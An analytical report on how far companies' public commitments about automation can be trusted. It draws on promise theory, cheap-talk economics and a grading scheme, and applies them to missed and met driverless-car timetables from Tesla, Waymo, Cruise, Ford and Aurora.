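# How reliable are companies' public commitments about the pace and limits of automation?

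## What companies promise about automation and when they have reason to keep it

Companies that build automated systems often announce in advance when a driverless car will go on sale, which jobs robots will not do, or which tests an AI model must pass before release. In 2016 twenty carmakers pledged to fit automatic emergency braking to at least 95 percent of their new light vehicles for the U.S. market. All twenty had done so by the August 2023 deadline, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). In 2023 the AI company Anthropic pledged to pause development if its models became too capable for its safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

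Anyone relying on a company's public commitment about automation needs to know what the company has bound itself to and whether it will still have reason to comply when compliance becomes expensive.

### Forecasts, targets, limits and conditions

A commitment is a company's public statement that it will or will not do something. It is voluntary if no law, permit or contract requires the company to keep it. Much of what companies announce about automation sounds like a commitment but is something weaker.

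A forecast describes what the company expects to happen, including things it does not control. "Our cars will drive themselves by the end of next year" is usually a forecast. A timetable is a forecast or commitment with a date attached. A target is a result the company is working toward but does not promise to reach. A limit rules something out, such as layoffs because of robots or driverless trips in snow. A conditional commitment applies only once a stated condition is met. Anthropic's pledge had this form. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes it as a duty to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

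Missing a forecast and breaking a promise are different failures. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, explains the difference with an example. A friend has hired a coach to take people to a demonstration on Saturday and wants to know whether to keep you a seat. You have not decided, but you predict that you will come. You now owe your friend sincerity, reasonable grounds for the prediction, and a warning if you learn that you won't be there, but you are not obliged to come. If you had promised, you would have to come even if you had given a warning. Owens adds that a speaker can announce a firm intention and still decline the obligation. It makes sense to say "I have decided to go, but I'm not promising", and the friend can still plan around it.

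By this standard, a carmaker that misses its date for driverless cars has not broken a promise if it believed the date, had grounds for it, and said so once it knew it would miss it. But if it promised to keep a feature switched off until a regulator approved it, and then switched it on early, giving notice does not excuse it. A long run of missed forecasts still counts heavily against a company, because it casts doubt on whether the company had grounds for them and, eventually, on whether it believed them.

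American securities law draws a similar line but is more lenient to forecasters than Owens is. The U.S. Code protects "forward-looking statements", which include management's plans and objectives for future operations, from private suits by investors. The protection applies if the company attaches meaningful warnings, or if the investors fail to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. It does not cover statements a company makes in connection with an initial public offering. The provision also creates no duty to update a forecast, so it has no equivalent of Owens's duty to warn. A company's silence about an old date is therefore poor evidence that it still believes the date.

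Courts have applied these rules to Tesla more than once. Investors sued the carmaker and its chief executive, Elon Musk, over statements from 2019 to 2023, including eight about when its cars would reach full autonomy. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the suit in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). The judges held that at least four of the eight statements were clearly opinions and that the investors had not adequately alleged that Musk disbelieved them. In an earlier case, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021), the same court also protected Tesla's goal of building 5,000 cars a week as an aspiration, even though factory staff had suggested to Musk that the goal was unreasonable.

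Companies face more legal risk from claims about the present than from timetables. From October 2016 to August 2024, Tesla told customers on its website that its cars already contained the hardware for full self-driving. In August 2025, a federal judge allowed California buyers to sue over that claim as a class (Carrier Management, 2025). The court had earlier dismissed the buyers' warranty claims but let their fraud and negligence claims proceed, according to *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (Tushnet, 2025). Certifying a class does not decide who is right, but the buyers could point to a claim that was either true or false on the day they paid, which a timetable seldom provides.

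Some companies now distinguish their promises from their goals. In announcing the policy that replaced its pause pledge, Anthropic (2026) contrasts "hard commitments" with "public goals" on which it will grade its own progress. This distinction gives readers reason not to treat the goals as promises.

### Why companies say these things at all

Investors are the most obvious audience for these promises. The law firm Cooley (2026) observes that markets reward AI innovation, which gives companies strong reasons to talk up what they can do. It counts seven shareholder securities suits over AI claims in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025. Customers matter too, particularly when they pay in advance for a promised capability, as buyers of Tesla's self-driving package did.

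Promises of restraint also reach workers, rivals and lawmakers. An engineer who worries about dangerous AI may choose an employer partly on its safety rules. Warehouse workers are more likely to cooperate with new robots if management has told them their jobs are safe, and a public assurance commits management to less than a clause in a labor contract would. Anthropic says it intended its policy partly as an internal "forcing function" that would make staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. It also hoped rivals would copy the policy and lawmakers would draw on it.

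Governments sometimes ask companies directly for promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores sixteen companies on eight commitments that the White House obtained from 2023 onward. A government can get a pledge faster than it can pass a statute, and by pledging, a company may reduce the pressure for a statute or help to shape one.

A public statement reaches people who want to hear different things. An early date for driverless trucks, for example, pleases shareholders and alarms truck drivers. A company may describe its promises differently to regulators and courts, which can punish it. Tesla told California regulators that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement" when he gave his dates, which is much weaker than having a plan. When investors sued, Tesla's lawyers argued that several of the statements about timelines and safety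 were "mere puffing", optimism too vague for any reasonable investor to rely on, as Electrek reported. The trial judge largely sided with Tesla, finding that most of the statements were protected forecasts, too general to support a suit, or not false when Musk made them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024).

### Cheap talk and costly signals

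In economics, "cheap talk" means costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may still affect what the listener believes (Farrell and Rabin, *Cheap Talk*, 1996). Farrell and Rabin argue that such talk is not necessarily worthless, and that its value depends on whether the speaker would want the listener to believe the message even if it were false.

Their example is a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer with one demanding job and one easy job. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she will tell the truth and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so her claim carries no information. In a middle case, she wants to seem somewhat abler than she is, but not so able that she gets a job she can't handle. The employer would then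 discount any exact claim, and Sally would inflate it to compensate, so exact claims can't be trusted. Rough claims can still be believed, because claiming the next category up would exaggerate her ability more than she wants. The more someone wants to exaggerate, the vaguer their claims must be to be credible.

A startup raising money for driverless trucks wants investors to believe it will launch soon, whether the real date is two years away or ten. When it tells a supplier how many sensors it needs next year, it is much more believable, because it will have to pay for the surplus if the number is too high and go without if it is too low.

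Statements of intention can also be tested by whether being believed would give the speaker a reason to follow through. Farrell and Rabin call a message that passes this test "self-committing". "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner", said to a friend who wants to eat with you, passes easily, but a pledge of hard work between two selfish partners fails. In their example, each partner gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack; if only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does, so the pledge changes nothing. A company's promise to be careful while its rivals race can have the same structure.

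A costly signal is the alternative. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price on failing to make good. Its researchers distinguish four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that will be embarrassing or expensive to abandon.
- Sunk costs are costs priced in from the start, such as building a large test facility.
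- Installment costs fall due later and keep falling due, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time depending on how it acts.

Holding back a finished product can also signal that a company's concern is sincere. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how, in April 2026, Anthropic declined to release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public because of its hacking abilities and gave access to selected partners instead. Forgoing general sales is expensive, which makes the stated worry more believable than a press release would. But the signal is ambiguous, because withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is also good publicity.

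### The arithmetic of keeping a promise

Thomas Hobbes thought that promises draw their strength "from Feare of some evill consequence upon the rupture", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes. A simple model puts that thought into four quantities. Let C be what the company gives up by keeping its promise instead of breaking it: money spent on safeguards, revenue delayed, ground lost to competitors. Let d be the chance that outsiders find out about a breach. R is the loss of reputation if they do, and L is the legal or contractual penalty. Breaking the promise then costs the company d(R + L) on average, and a company that consults only its own interest keeps the promise when

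C < d(R + L)

In an invented example, a company has promised not to run driverless cars at night until it completes a testing program that costs $200 million (C). If it cheats and outsiders discover it, it loses $250 million in reputation (R) and $150 million in penalties (L). If the chance of discovery, d, is 0.3, the expected cost of cheating is 0.3 × $400 million = $120 million, so breaking the promise is cheaper than keeping it. If d is 0.9, the expected cost is $360 million and keeping the promise is cheaper. The break-even point is d = C/(R + L), here 0.5. The two cases differ only in how easily outsiders can check, not in the company's character, the wording of the promise or the size of the penalty.

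Without the legal penalty, the promise is purely voluntary and the break-even point rises to 200/250, or 0.8. A voluntary commitment therefore needs much better monitoring than a legally backed one to give the same assurance.

If the penalty is restored but C rises to $500 million because a rival has launched early, no amount of monitoring is enough, since even certain exposure costs only $400 million. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call the equivalent problem between states the "power shift problem": a penalty that looks heavy now may be trivial compared with what a country could later gain from overwhelming AI capabilities. Companies are not states, but their promises have the same problem when a small market becomes huge.

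There is also reason to doubt R. Reputation works only when monitoring is accurate and players are patient, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes in summarizing earlier research, and contracts are incomplete and costly to enforce. At d = 0.7 and C = 200, the company should keep its promise, because 0.7 × 400 = 280, which is more than C. But if its managers expect to leave soon and count only half of the reputational loss, the total falls to 0.7 × (125 + 150), or about 193, and they break it. The reputational loss also depends on whether the audience objects to the breach. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when the breach helped the United States. Shareholders may be similarly unwilling to punish a company for dropping a safety limit that was holding back sales.

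The model also shows how different costly signals affect a company's incentive to keep a promise. Tying hands raises R or L. Money already spent on safeguards does not punish a later breach, but it can lower C because the company has already covered that expense. Installment costs raise d by giving outsiders something to watch.

### Where the model fails

People sometimes keep promises because they meant them. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. It is unclear how far this observation about individuals applies to corporations, but a company whose founders believe in a safety rule may keep to it even when doing so costs the company much more than it gains. Sincerity helps less with forecasts, because someone who honestly believes a wrong date will miss it anyway.

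In the model, the company is a single calculating decision-maker, but in practice the engineers who would have to carry out a breach can object, resign or talk to a journalist. Anthropic says its original policy pushed it to build stronger safeguards. This is the company's own account, but it is consistent with the idea that a promise can bind a company through its staff as well as through fear of exposure.

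A promise that was credible when made can lose its credibility if the leaders who made it are replaced or come to want different things. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift problem." A new chief executive, for example, may feel little embarrassment about dropping a promise inherited from a predecessor.

The largest factor the inequality omits is inability. Neither a certain penalty nor fear of exposure will produce a car that can drive itself if the engineers do not know how to build one. In the California buyers' case, the judge pointed to Tesla's inability to "demonstrate a long-distance autonomous drive with any of its vehicles". The inequality is therefore a better guide to limits than to timetables. Breaching a limit is usually a choice, because a company can usually keep one by refraining from something, but a company can miss a timetable even when everyone involved badly wants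 to meet it.

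## How to turn a public statement into a claim that can be checked

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a company kept a commitment, usually because nobody specified in advance what it required. In January 2025 Elon Musk said Tesla would launch unsupervised driving as a paid service in Austin, Texas, in June. Tesla opened a paid service there in June, with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car, and observers disagreed about whether it had done what Musk said. Writing down a specific claim before the deadline would have narrowed the disagreement to one or two points.

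### Writing the claim down

The first step is to record the speaker's own words, because paraphrases tend to lose terms that matter later. *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus* (Steiner, 2025) includes a transcript of the January earnings call. Steiner's introduction gives the launch date as "by June 2025", but in the transcript Musk says "in June", which gives Tesla up to a month longer. The record should also include all three versions of Musk's statement: that Tesla would launch "unsupervised full self-driving as a paid service in Austin in June", that the team felt confident of an initial launch with "no one in the car", and that Teslas would be "in the wild with no one in them".

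It helps to save a dated copy at the same time, since companies remove old material. Hetzner (2025) notes in *Tesla bulls have been waiting years for this day* that Tesla introduced its self-driving package in 2016 with a staged video it has since taken down.

The next step is to identify who is bound by the statement. Musk was speaking as chief executive on Tesla's investor call, so the statement is Tesla's. The Driven (2025) reported that in May a fan asked him on X whether the service would be open to the public by the end of June, and he replied "Sure". That one-word reply is weaker evidence of what Tesla committed to, and it should have a separate entry. When a subsidiary or a trade association makes the statement, the entry should name the company that would have to act.

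The next step is to write down the act, the quantity, the place and the deadline. Here the act is launching a paid ride service without supervision, the place is Austin and the deadline is June 30, 2025. Musk gave no quantity. He spoke of an "initial launch" and of putting a toe in the water, so a handful of cars would fulfill the commitment. Writing "none stated" for anything the speaker left out keeps graders from holding the company to a number it never gave.

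The next step is to identify the statement's conditions and exits, meaning any wording that lets the company delay, weaken or miss the commitment. Tesla's head of investor relations opened the call by warning that actual results could differ materially from the company's predictions, which is standard wording used to protect forecasts legally. In June, Musk called the June 22 launch date tentative and said it could shift for safety reasons. Other common exits are regulatory approval, the word "eventually", and a competitor clause, which lets a company relax a commitment if its rivals do not observe a similar one.

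The last step is to name, before the deadline, the evidence that would show whether the commitment was kept. Someone did this for the Austin launch on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on forecasts. The question *Will Tesla launch unsupervised full self driving as a paid service* was to resolve "no" if the service required human supervision or safety drivers. It closed in April 2025 without a verdict, so nobody applied the test. A fuller version would have set rules for employees in the passenger seat and people watching from a control room.

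### The five grades

Before the deadline, the grader also marks one element of the claim as its core, the part without which the rest would be worth little to the people relying on it. The grades then follow from these rules:

| Grade | Decision rule |
|---|---|
| Kept | The company did the core act by the deadline and met every other recorded element. For a limit, it stayed within the limit for the whole period. |
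| Partly kept | The company did the core act by the deadline but missed another element, such as the quantity or the place. |
| Broken | The deadline passed without the core act, or the company did what it had ruled out. |
| Revised | The company announced a change before the deadline arrived or the condition arose. |
| Lapsed | The company dropped the commitment without announcing it, and no deadline or condition had yet put it to the test. |

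Suppose a warehouse operator promises to publish an injury audit of all its robotic sites by December 31, and the grader marks publication as the core of the promise. If the operator publishes on time but covers only half the sites, the promise is partly kept. The promise is broken if the complete audit comes out in March, with a slippage of about three months. Slippage needs its own column because a company gets the same grade whether it is a week late or five years late.

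The grade "broken" describes only the outcome, so a company that missed an honest forecast gets the same grade as one that went back on a promise. The log should therefore also record whether the statement was a forecast or a promise.

If the operator announces in September that the audit will come the following June, the grade is "revised." That grade does not excuse a company that made a promise rather than a forecast, so the log should keep both wordings and note whether the new one is weaker and how much notice the company gave. A change announced the night before a deadline is hard to tell from a miss, so graders should set a minimum notice period in advance. Thirty days seems reasonable for a promise made a year ahead.

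Deleting a promise without notice should not cancel its deadline. If the operator removes the promise from its website in September, the grade on December 31 is still "broken". Otherwise any company could turn a broken promise into a lapsed one by editing a web page. "Lapsed" is for commitments that the company has quietly stopped repeating and observing, and that have either no date or a condition that has not yet arisen.

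A conditional commitment gets no grade until its condition arises. If an AI company promises to pause when a model passes a danger threshold, and no model passes it, the company has complied without having to act. Counting the promise as kept would reward companies for making promises about remote events. A grader can still check whether the company ran the tests that would detect the condition. If the company announced a higher threshold before any model reached the old one, the grader marks the commitment as revised.

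The hardest choice is whether to grade the literal wording or what listeners were led to expect. A literal reading is easier for another grader to reproduce, but it favors companies that word their statements carefully. A purposive reading, based on what a reasonable member of the audience would have expected, catches evasions but lets graders read their own hopes into the text, so evidence of the expectation should date from before the outcome. Recording both grades is useful. When they differ, the purposive grade is usually the better guide to the company's next statement, because people plan around what they expect to happen.

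### Grading the Austin launch

On June 22, 2025, Tesla began carrying a few hand-picked users around a small part of Austin for a flat fare of $4.20, with a human "safety monitor" in the front passenger seat, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Launches Long-Promised Robotaxi Service for Select Riders* (2025). Tesla confirmed the monitor's presence in its *Form 8-K* (2025), filed in July, which described a launch "with a safety rider" and said the service would "eventually" run without one.

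| Element of the January statement | June 2025 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid service | $4.20 a ride | Yes |
| In Austin | A small part of the city | Yes |
| In June | June 22 | Yes |
| No one in the car | Employee in the front passenger seat | No |
| Unsupervised | Driver's seat empty, employee watching | Disputed |

A literal grader treats launching a paid service as the main act and the rest as terms attached to it. Tesla launched the service on time but failed at least one term, so the grade is partly kept. Even a literal grader has to interpret "no one" as no one working for Tesla, since a paying rider is in the car. Tesla also reported in the same filing that a new Model Y drove itself for about 30 minutes from the factory to its buyer's home later in June. A generous grader could count that as some support for "in the wild", but it was one car and it had no paying rider.

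On a purposive reading, the grade is "broken" because the core of the statement, that by June the software would no longer need a Tesla employee in the car, did not come true. An investor would reasonably have understood the statement that way. On the January call, Musk acknowledged that people compared him to the boy who cried wolf, but insisted that this time there was a wolf. He told investors that thousands of cars a day were already driving around Tesla's Fremont factory with no one in them.

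Musk's January wording still stood at the deadline, although Tesla could argue that he had already revised it. On May 29 he wrote that test cars in Austin had "no one in driver's seat", a narrower phrase than January's, and a Tesla engineer was in the passenger seat during that week's test, according to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Really Wants You To Believe A Tesla Robotaxi Is Launching* (2025). But he was describing a test, and he did not say in that post that the paid service would carry monitors too.

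Published verdicts differ in a similar way. Hetzner (2025), in *Tesla's robotaxi service launched last week*, wrote that Musk delivered on his timetable "in a basic sense". DSHR's Blog (2025) quotes the commentator Brad Templeton, who understood the promise to be "no one in the vehicle" and judged that launch "not ready". Stumpf (2025), in *Tesla's Big Robotaxi Promises Fall Flat As 2025 Comes To A Close*, credited Tesla with launching in June but not with launching empty cars.

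People also disagreed about public access. Bettors on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, had staked $7.2 million on a June launch, and those who had bet on success were about to lose because the terms excluded invite-only services. Musk had not mentioned public access in the January passage, so a grader relying only on that passage should not count the invitations against him. His "Sure" in May is a separate entry, and he did worse on it.

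The betting rules on supervision also changed. For one June 2025 market, whose terms appear on the market-listing site Struct, the only supervision requirement was an empty driver's seat. The terms of a December market, *Tesla launches unsupervised full self driving (FSD) by...?* (2025), ruled out any service that a human continuously supervises, whether on site or remotely. The Austin cars of June would meet the earlier requirement but fail the later one if the monitors were watching the road.

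The monitors' actions are therefore important. Electrek reported that they intervened soon after the launch, and added that outsiders would find it hard to confirm how much Tesla was operating the cars remotely. In December, according to Stumpf, monitors still rode with their fingers over an emergency switch hidden in the door handle.

A reasonable argument against grading Tesla's commitment "broken" appears in the discussion under Manifold's *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025). Level 4 means that a car needs no human supervision within its area of operation. The question's creator, a sceptic about Tesla, suggested in 2026 that the monitors may not have been essential to safety, because someone in the passenger seat can do little to prevent a sudden crash. If so, the software may have been better than its critics thought. But Musk had said who would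 be in the car, and the quality of the software doesn't affect whether that was true. "Broken" is the better grade for anyone who was relying on Tesla to run the service without staff on board.

The length of the delay is harder to determine. Tesla began offering rides without a monitor in the car on January 22, 2026, nearly seven months after the deadline, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Tesla's head of AI said in a post quoted by Claims Journal (2026) that only "a few" vehicles ran that way at first. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously. The log should give the delay as a range, from about seven months for the first cars without a monitor on board to almost fourteen months for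 the fleet.

### How errors get into the record

A grader who collects only the notorious failures, which are easy to find, will conclude that companies never deliver. Musk complained on the January call that the media report when he is late but never when he is early, and cited Tesla's Shanghai factory. The complaint is self-serving, but the bias he describes is a real risk. A grader can avoid it by choosing the source before looking up any outcomes, then logging every checkable statement in it. For the January call, that includes lesser-known statements such as the forecast of at least 50 percent growth in energy storage deployments and the plan to launch a cheaper car in the first half of the year.

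Repeated promises also distort the count. Suppose a company keeps nine promises and makes a tenth every year for ten years without keeping it. The company has kept 90 percent of its promises (9 of 10) if the tenth is counted once, but 47 percent (9 of 19) if it is counted every time. By Stumpf's account, Musk said in September, October and December 2025 that the monitors would soon be gone. Those statements should be one entry with three dates. The repeats still help in judging how much to trust a new date from the same speaker.

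Relying on headlines and summaries causes errors in both directions. Mathews (2025), written the evening of the January call, summarized the plan as a paid autonomous ride-hailing service and included the words "no one in the car" only in a quotation further down. A grader working from the summary could easily have marked the June launch as kept. When Tesla took the monitors out of some cars the following January, most coverage missed that the monitors were trailing them in chase cars, as The Drive (2026) pointed out.

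Missing disclosure is not a breach unless the company promised to disclose. Fortune (2025) reported that a month before the launch, Tesla had not said what level of autonomy its cars would use. That made the January statement harder to check but did not breach it. If the evidence is missing, the entry stays ungraded, with a note of what evidence would settle it. But a company that promised a report by a certain date and published nothing has broken that promise. Scores built from public disclosures, such as the 30-indicator scoring of the White House commitments, need particular care because a company can act on a commitment without disclosing it.

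Two people should grade each entry without seeing each other's answers. Raw agreement overstates how consistent they are, since some matches happen by chance. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the share of entries on which they agree and e is the share expected by chance. If each grader marks 50 percent of entries kept, 20 percent partly kept, 20 percent broken, 5 percent revised and 5 percent lapsed, then e is 0.335, and agreement on 80 percent of entries gives a kappa of about 0.70. A low kappa usually means the rules are vague, and the graders should rewrite them before grading any more entries.

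Publishing the log lets other people correct it. The Manifold question on level 4 robotaxis is a good model, with numbered rules, dated updates, and a creator who promised to resolve it fairly despite holding a position in the market. It also shows how rules can change. In an October 2025 copy of the page, Tesla had until "soon" after August 31 to be open about remote operation, and "soon" was still undefined. By April 2026 the deadline was June 22, 2026. The creator had also tentatively proposed a new condition in November, that driverless mileage should grow roughly exponentially in the year after the launch. A written claim is meant to prevent people from adding conditions after the event, but because the page dated the change, anyone could see it and object. When two graders still disagree after discussion, the log should show both grades and the element they disagree on.

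## Vehicle timetables and what was delivered

Companies met two of fifteen prominent timetables for driverless cars and trucks. Both were promises by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, to expand a working service to more cities. The median delay across all fifteen is at least 21 months. By contrast, all twenty carmakers that made the 2016 automatic braking pledge kept it.

### The original promises

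In a December 2015 interview with Fortune (2015), Musk forecast "complete autonomy in approximately two years", meaning a car less likely to crash than a human driver. He expected regulatory approval to take at least another year after that, so slow approvals do not explain why he missed the forecast. A month later he wrote that in about two years an owner in Los Angeles should be able to summon a car from New York, in a post that Fortune (2016) reproduced. In October 2016 he set a goal of demonstrating a drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, with nobody touching the car, even to charge it. In April 2019 he said Tesla would "for sure" have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

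Musk gave a new date for full autonomy in every year from 2015 to 2023. In November 2018 he predicted it for "next year", and in July 2020, January 2021, April 2022 and May 2023 he predicted it for the current year. These statements count here as one commitment, with the first date as the deadline.

That rule changes the result for the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. In April 2022 Musk said Tesla aspired to build a purpose-made robotaxi in volume in 2024. In October 2024 he said he expected production in 2026, and it began slowly in April 2026. Tesla was on time by the later statement but about 16 months late by the earlier one.

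Tesla's promises for 2025 were mostly about scale. In July, Musk said its ride-hailing service would probably reach half the U.S. population by the end of the year. He also projected that it would operate in eight to ten metropolitan areas, and in October he said it would probably have 500 cars around Austin and 1,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. On December 31, Stumpf found it operating in two areas, with perhaps three dozen cars in Austin and fewer than 150 in the Bay Area.

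In early 2018, Waymo planned to open a driverless ride service in Phoenix that year. In March it also announced a deal to add up to 20,000 electric Jaguar I-PACE cars "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips a day, according to Waymo's *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018). That wording set no firm deadline and no minimum number of cars. Waymo's partner, Jaguar Land Rover (2018), was more exact, saying it would build up to 20,000 in the first two years of production. Fortune (2018) reported that the cars would start joining Waymo's fleet in 2020. Together, those statements give a deadline of 2022.

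General Motors told investors in November 2017 that its Cruise unit would launch robotaxis in big cities in 2019. Ford said in August 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride-hailing service in 2021. A 2017 list copied into the forum thread *Predictions in mobility technology* shortens Ford's plan to "True Self-Driving by 2021", omitting the restriction to ride-hailing. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, told investors in 2021 that it would launch commercially in late 2023. These three companies' dates are the commonly reported ones, and anyone reusing them should first check the companies' exact wording.

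When a company gave only a year, the table uses December 31 of that year as the deadline, which favors the company. "Open" means the company had still not delivered as of early December 2026.

| Promise | Made | Due | Outcome | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: complete autonomy | Dec 2015 | Dec 2017 | Owners must still supervise their cars | Almost 9 years, open |
| Tesla: summon a car across the country | Jan 2016 | Jan 2018 | Not available | Almost 9 years, open |
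| Tesla: coast-to-coast drive, untouched | Oct 2016 | Dec 2017 | Apparently driven, but people did the charging | About 8 years |
| Tesla: a million robotaxis | Apr 2019 | Dec 2020 | About 1,300 | Almost 6 years, open |
| Tesla: purpose-built robotaxi in volume | Apr 2022 | Dec 2024 | Slow production from April 2026 | About 16 months |
| Tesla: paid Austin rides with no employee in the car | Jan 2025 | Jun 2025 | First such rides in January 2026 | About 7 months |
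| Tesla: service for half the U.S. population | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Parts of Texas, Florida and the Bay Area | 11 months, open |
| Tesla: 1,500 cars in Austin and the Bay Area | Oct 2025 | Dec 2025 | About 1,300 in all cities together | 11 months, open |
| Waymo: driverless service in Phoenix | Early 2018 | Dec 2018 | Opened on time with drivers; driverless for the public in October 2020 | About 21 months |
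| Waymo: up to 20,000 I-PACEs | Mar 2018 | Dec 2022 | About 4,000 cars of all models | Almost 4 years, open |
| Waymo: Austin and Atlanta | By Jan 2025 | Dec 2025 | Both opened in 2025 | None |
| Waymo: five more U.S. cities | By Jan 2026 | Dec 2026 | From 5 cities to 14 by September | None |
| GM Cruise: robotaxis in big cities | Nov 2017 | Dec 2019 | Paid driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 | About 30 months |
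| Ford: driverless ride-hailing cars | Aug 2016 | Dec 2021 | Ford gave up in October 2022 | Never delivered |
| Aurora: driverless trucks in service | 2021 | Dec 2023 | Dallas to Houston from about the end of April 2025 | About 16 months |

The coast-to-coast entry relies on weak evidence, a reader's comment in CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered*. The treatment of Cruise and Aurora is also generous, since GM shut Cruise down in December 2024 and Aurora put an observer back in its cabs soon after its launch.

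GM, Ford and Aurora announced postponements before their deadlines, so this report grades their commitments "revised" rather than "broken". It still measures the delay from the original date, because a city or freight customer that had planned around that date had to wait.

### How late, and how typical

Two of fifteen is 13 percent. The median delay across all fifteen promises is 21 months, the delay for Waymo's Phoenix service. This is a minimum, because it includes only the delay so far for promises that are still undelivered. If Tesla's two open promises from 2025 stay undelivered for another year, the median will rise.

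Tesla supplies eight of the fifteen entries, but the result does not depend on it. Without Tesla, the other companies met two of their seven, and the median is still 21 months. One could object that Tesla's first four entries all depended on solving the same problem and should count as a single failure. Merging them gives two met out of twelve and a median of 16 months.

The larger weakness is how the promises were chosen. They are well-known statements by well-known companies, so the set overrepresents notorious failures and leaves out dates that companies set shortly before an event and then met. Tesla has met several such dates. In January 2026, Musk said Cybercab production would start in April, and it did. A log of every dated statement by these companies would almost certainly show a better record than 13 percent.

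Another collection has an even worse record. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has tracked twenty predictions that senior executives made about self-driving cars, in a chart dating from 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and none had come true, even late, according to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). His sample probably also leans toward overoptimistic predictions, since they helped prompt him to publish more sober ones of his own (Brooks, 2023). He is a strict judge too, and does not count a car as driverless if it can ask a remote human for guidance, which excludes Waymo. A more lenient judge would count some of the predictions as late rather than unfulfilled, but would have trouble finding many that came true on time.

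The two samples give similar results for the early promises. Companies made eight of the fifteen promises in the table before 2020 and met none of those eight on time. Even after some allowance for how the promises were selected, a reasonable estimate is that almost none of the first driverless launches announced in those years happened by the stated date. Companies met two of the seven later promises, but both were expansions of a service that already carried the public, and two cases are too few to establish a rate.

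### Where the services stand in late 2026

Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). In California, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger, so mileage overstates how much transportation the service provides.

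Waymo opened to riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The service has grown despite new restrictions on its freeway driving.

In 2018, Waymo planned for 20,000 cars to provide a million trips a day, or 50 per car. It now provides roughly 71,000 trips a day with about 4,000 cars, or about 18 per car. That is about a fifth of the planned fleet and 7 percent of the planned trips.

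Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. That would match the number of Jaguars it had planned, but five years late and with different cars. The figures come from unnamed people interviewed by Semafor, so they are not a commitment on which Waymo can fairly be judged.

Tesla's service is smaller but growing quickly. According to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, in November it carried riders in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami, and in the Bay Area with supervising drivers. If Dallas and Fort Worth count as one metropolitan area and the supervised Bay Area service is included, Tesla had by then reached eight areas, the low end of the eight to ten that Musk had promised for 2025.

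In the week ending October 18, Tesla reported 438,000 miles in Austin without a safety monitor, more than Waymo's weekly average of 406,000 there. Musk declared that the race "was never a real contest". However, Lambert (2026) points out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo's average was for April through June, because it publishes mileage about three months after each quarter ends. Across all cities, Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in that quarter, about seven times Tesla's best week of 558,000.

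Tesla announced on December 2 that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not explain whether the total includes miles with a human supervisor, so the weekly driverless figures are the better measure of progress. The fleet estimate of more than 1,300 vehicles comes from Robotaxi Tracker, a volunteer project that combines crowdsourced and public data.

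A missed date is weak evidence that the technology will never work. Someone who concluded in 2019 that robotaxis would never arrive would have been wrong, since Waymo has driven 271 million miles without a human driver since 2020. It drove 51 million of those, almost a fifth, in the second quarter of 2026.

Brooks made a version of that mistake. In 2018 he predicted that no major U.S. city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose their pickup and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, though he still objected to the remote helpers. In January 2026 he judged that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service", but within the year Tesla was running cars without monitors in eight cities.

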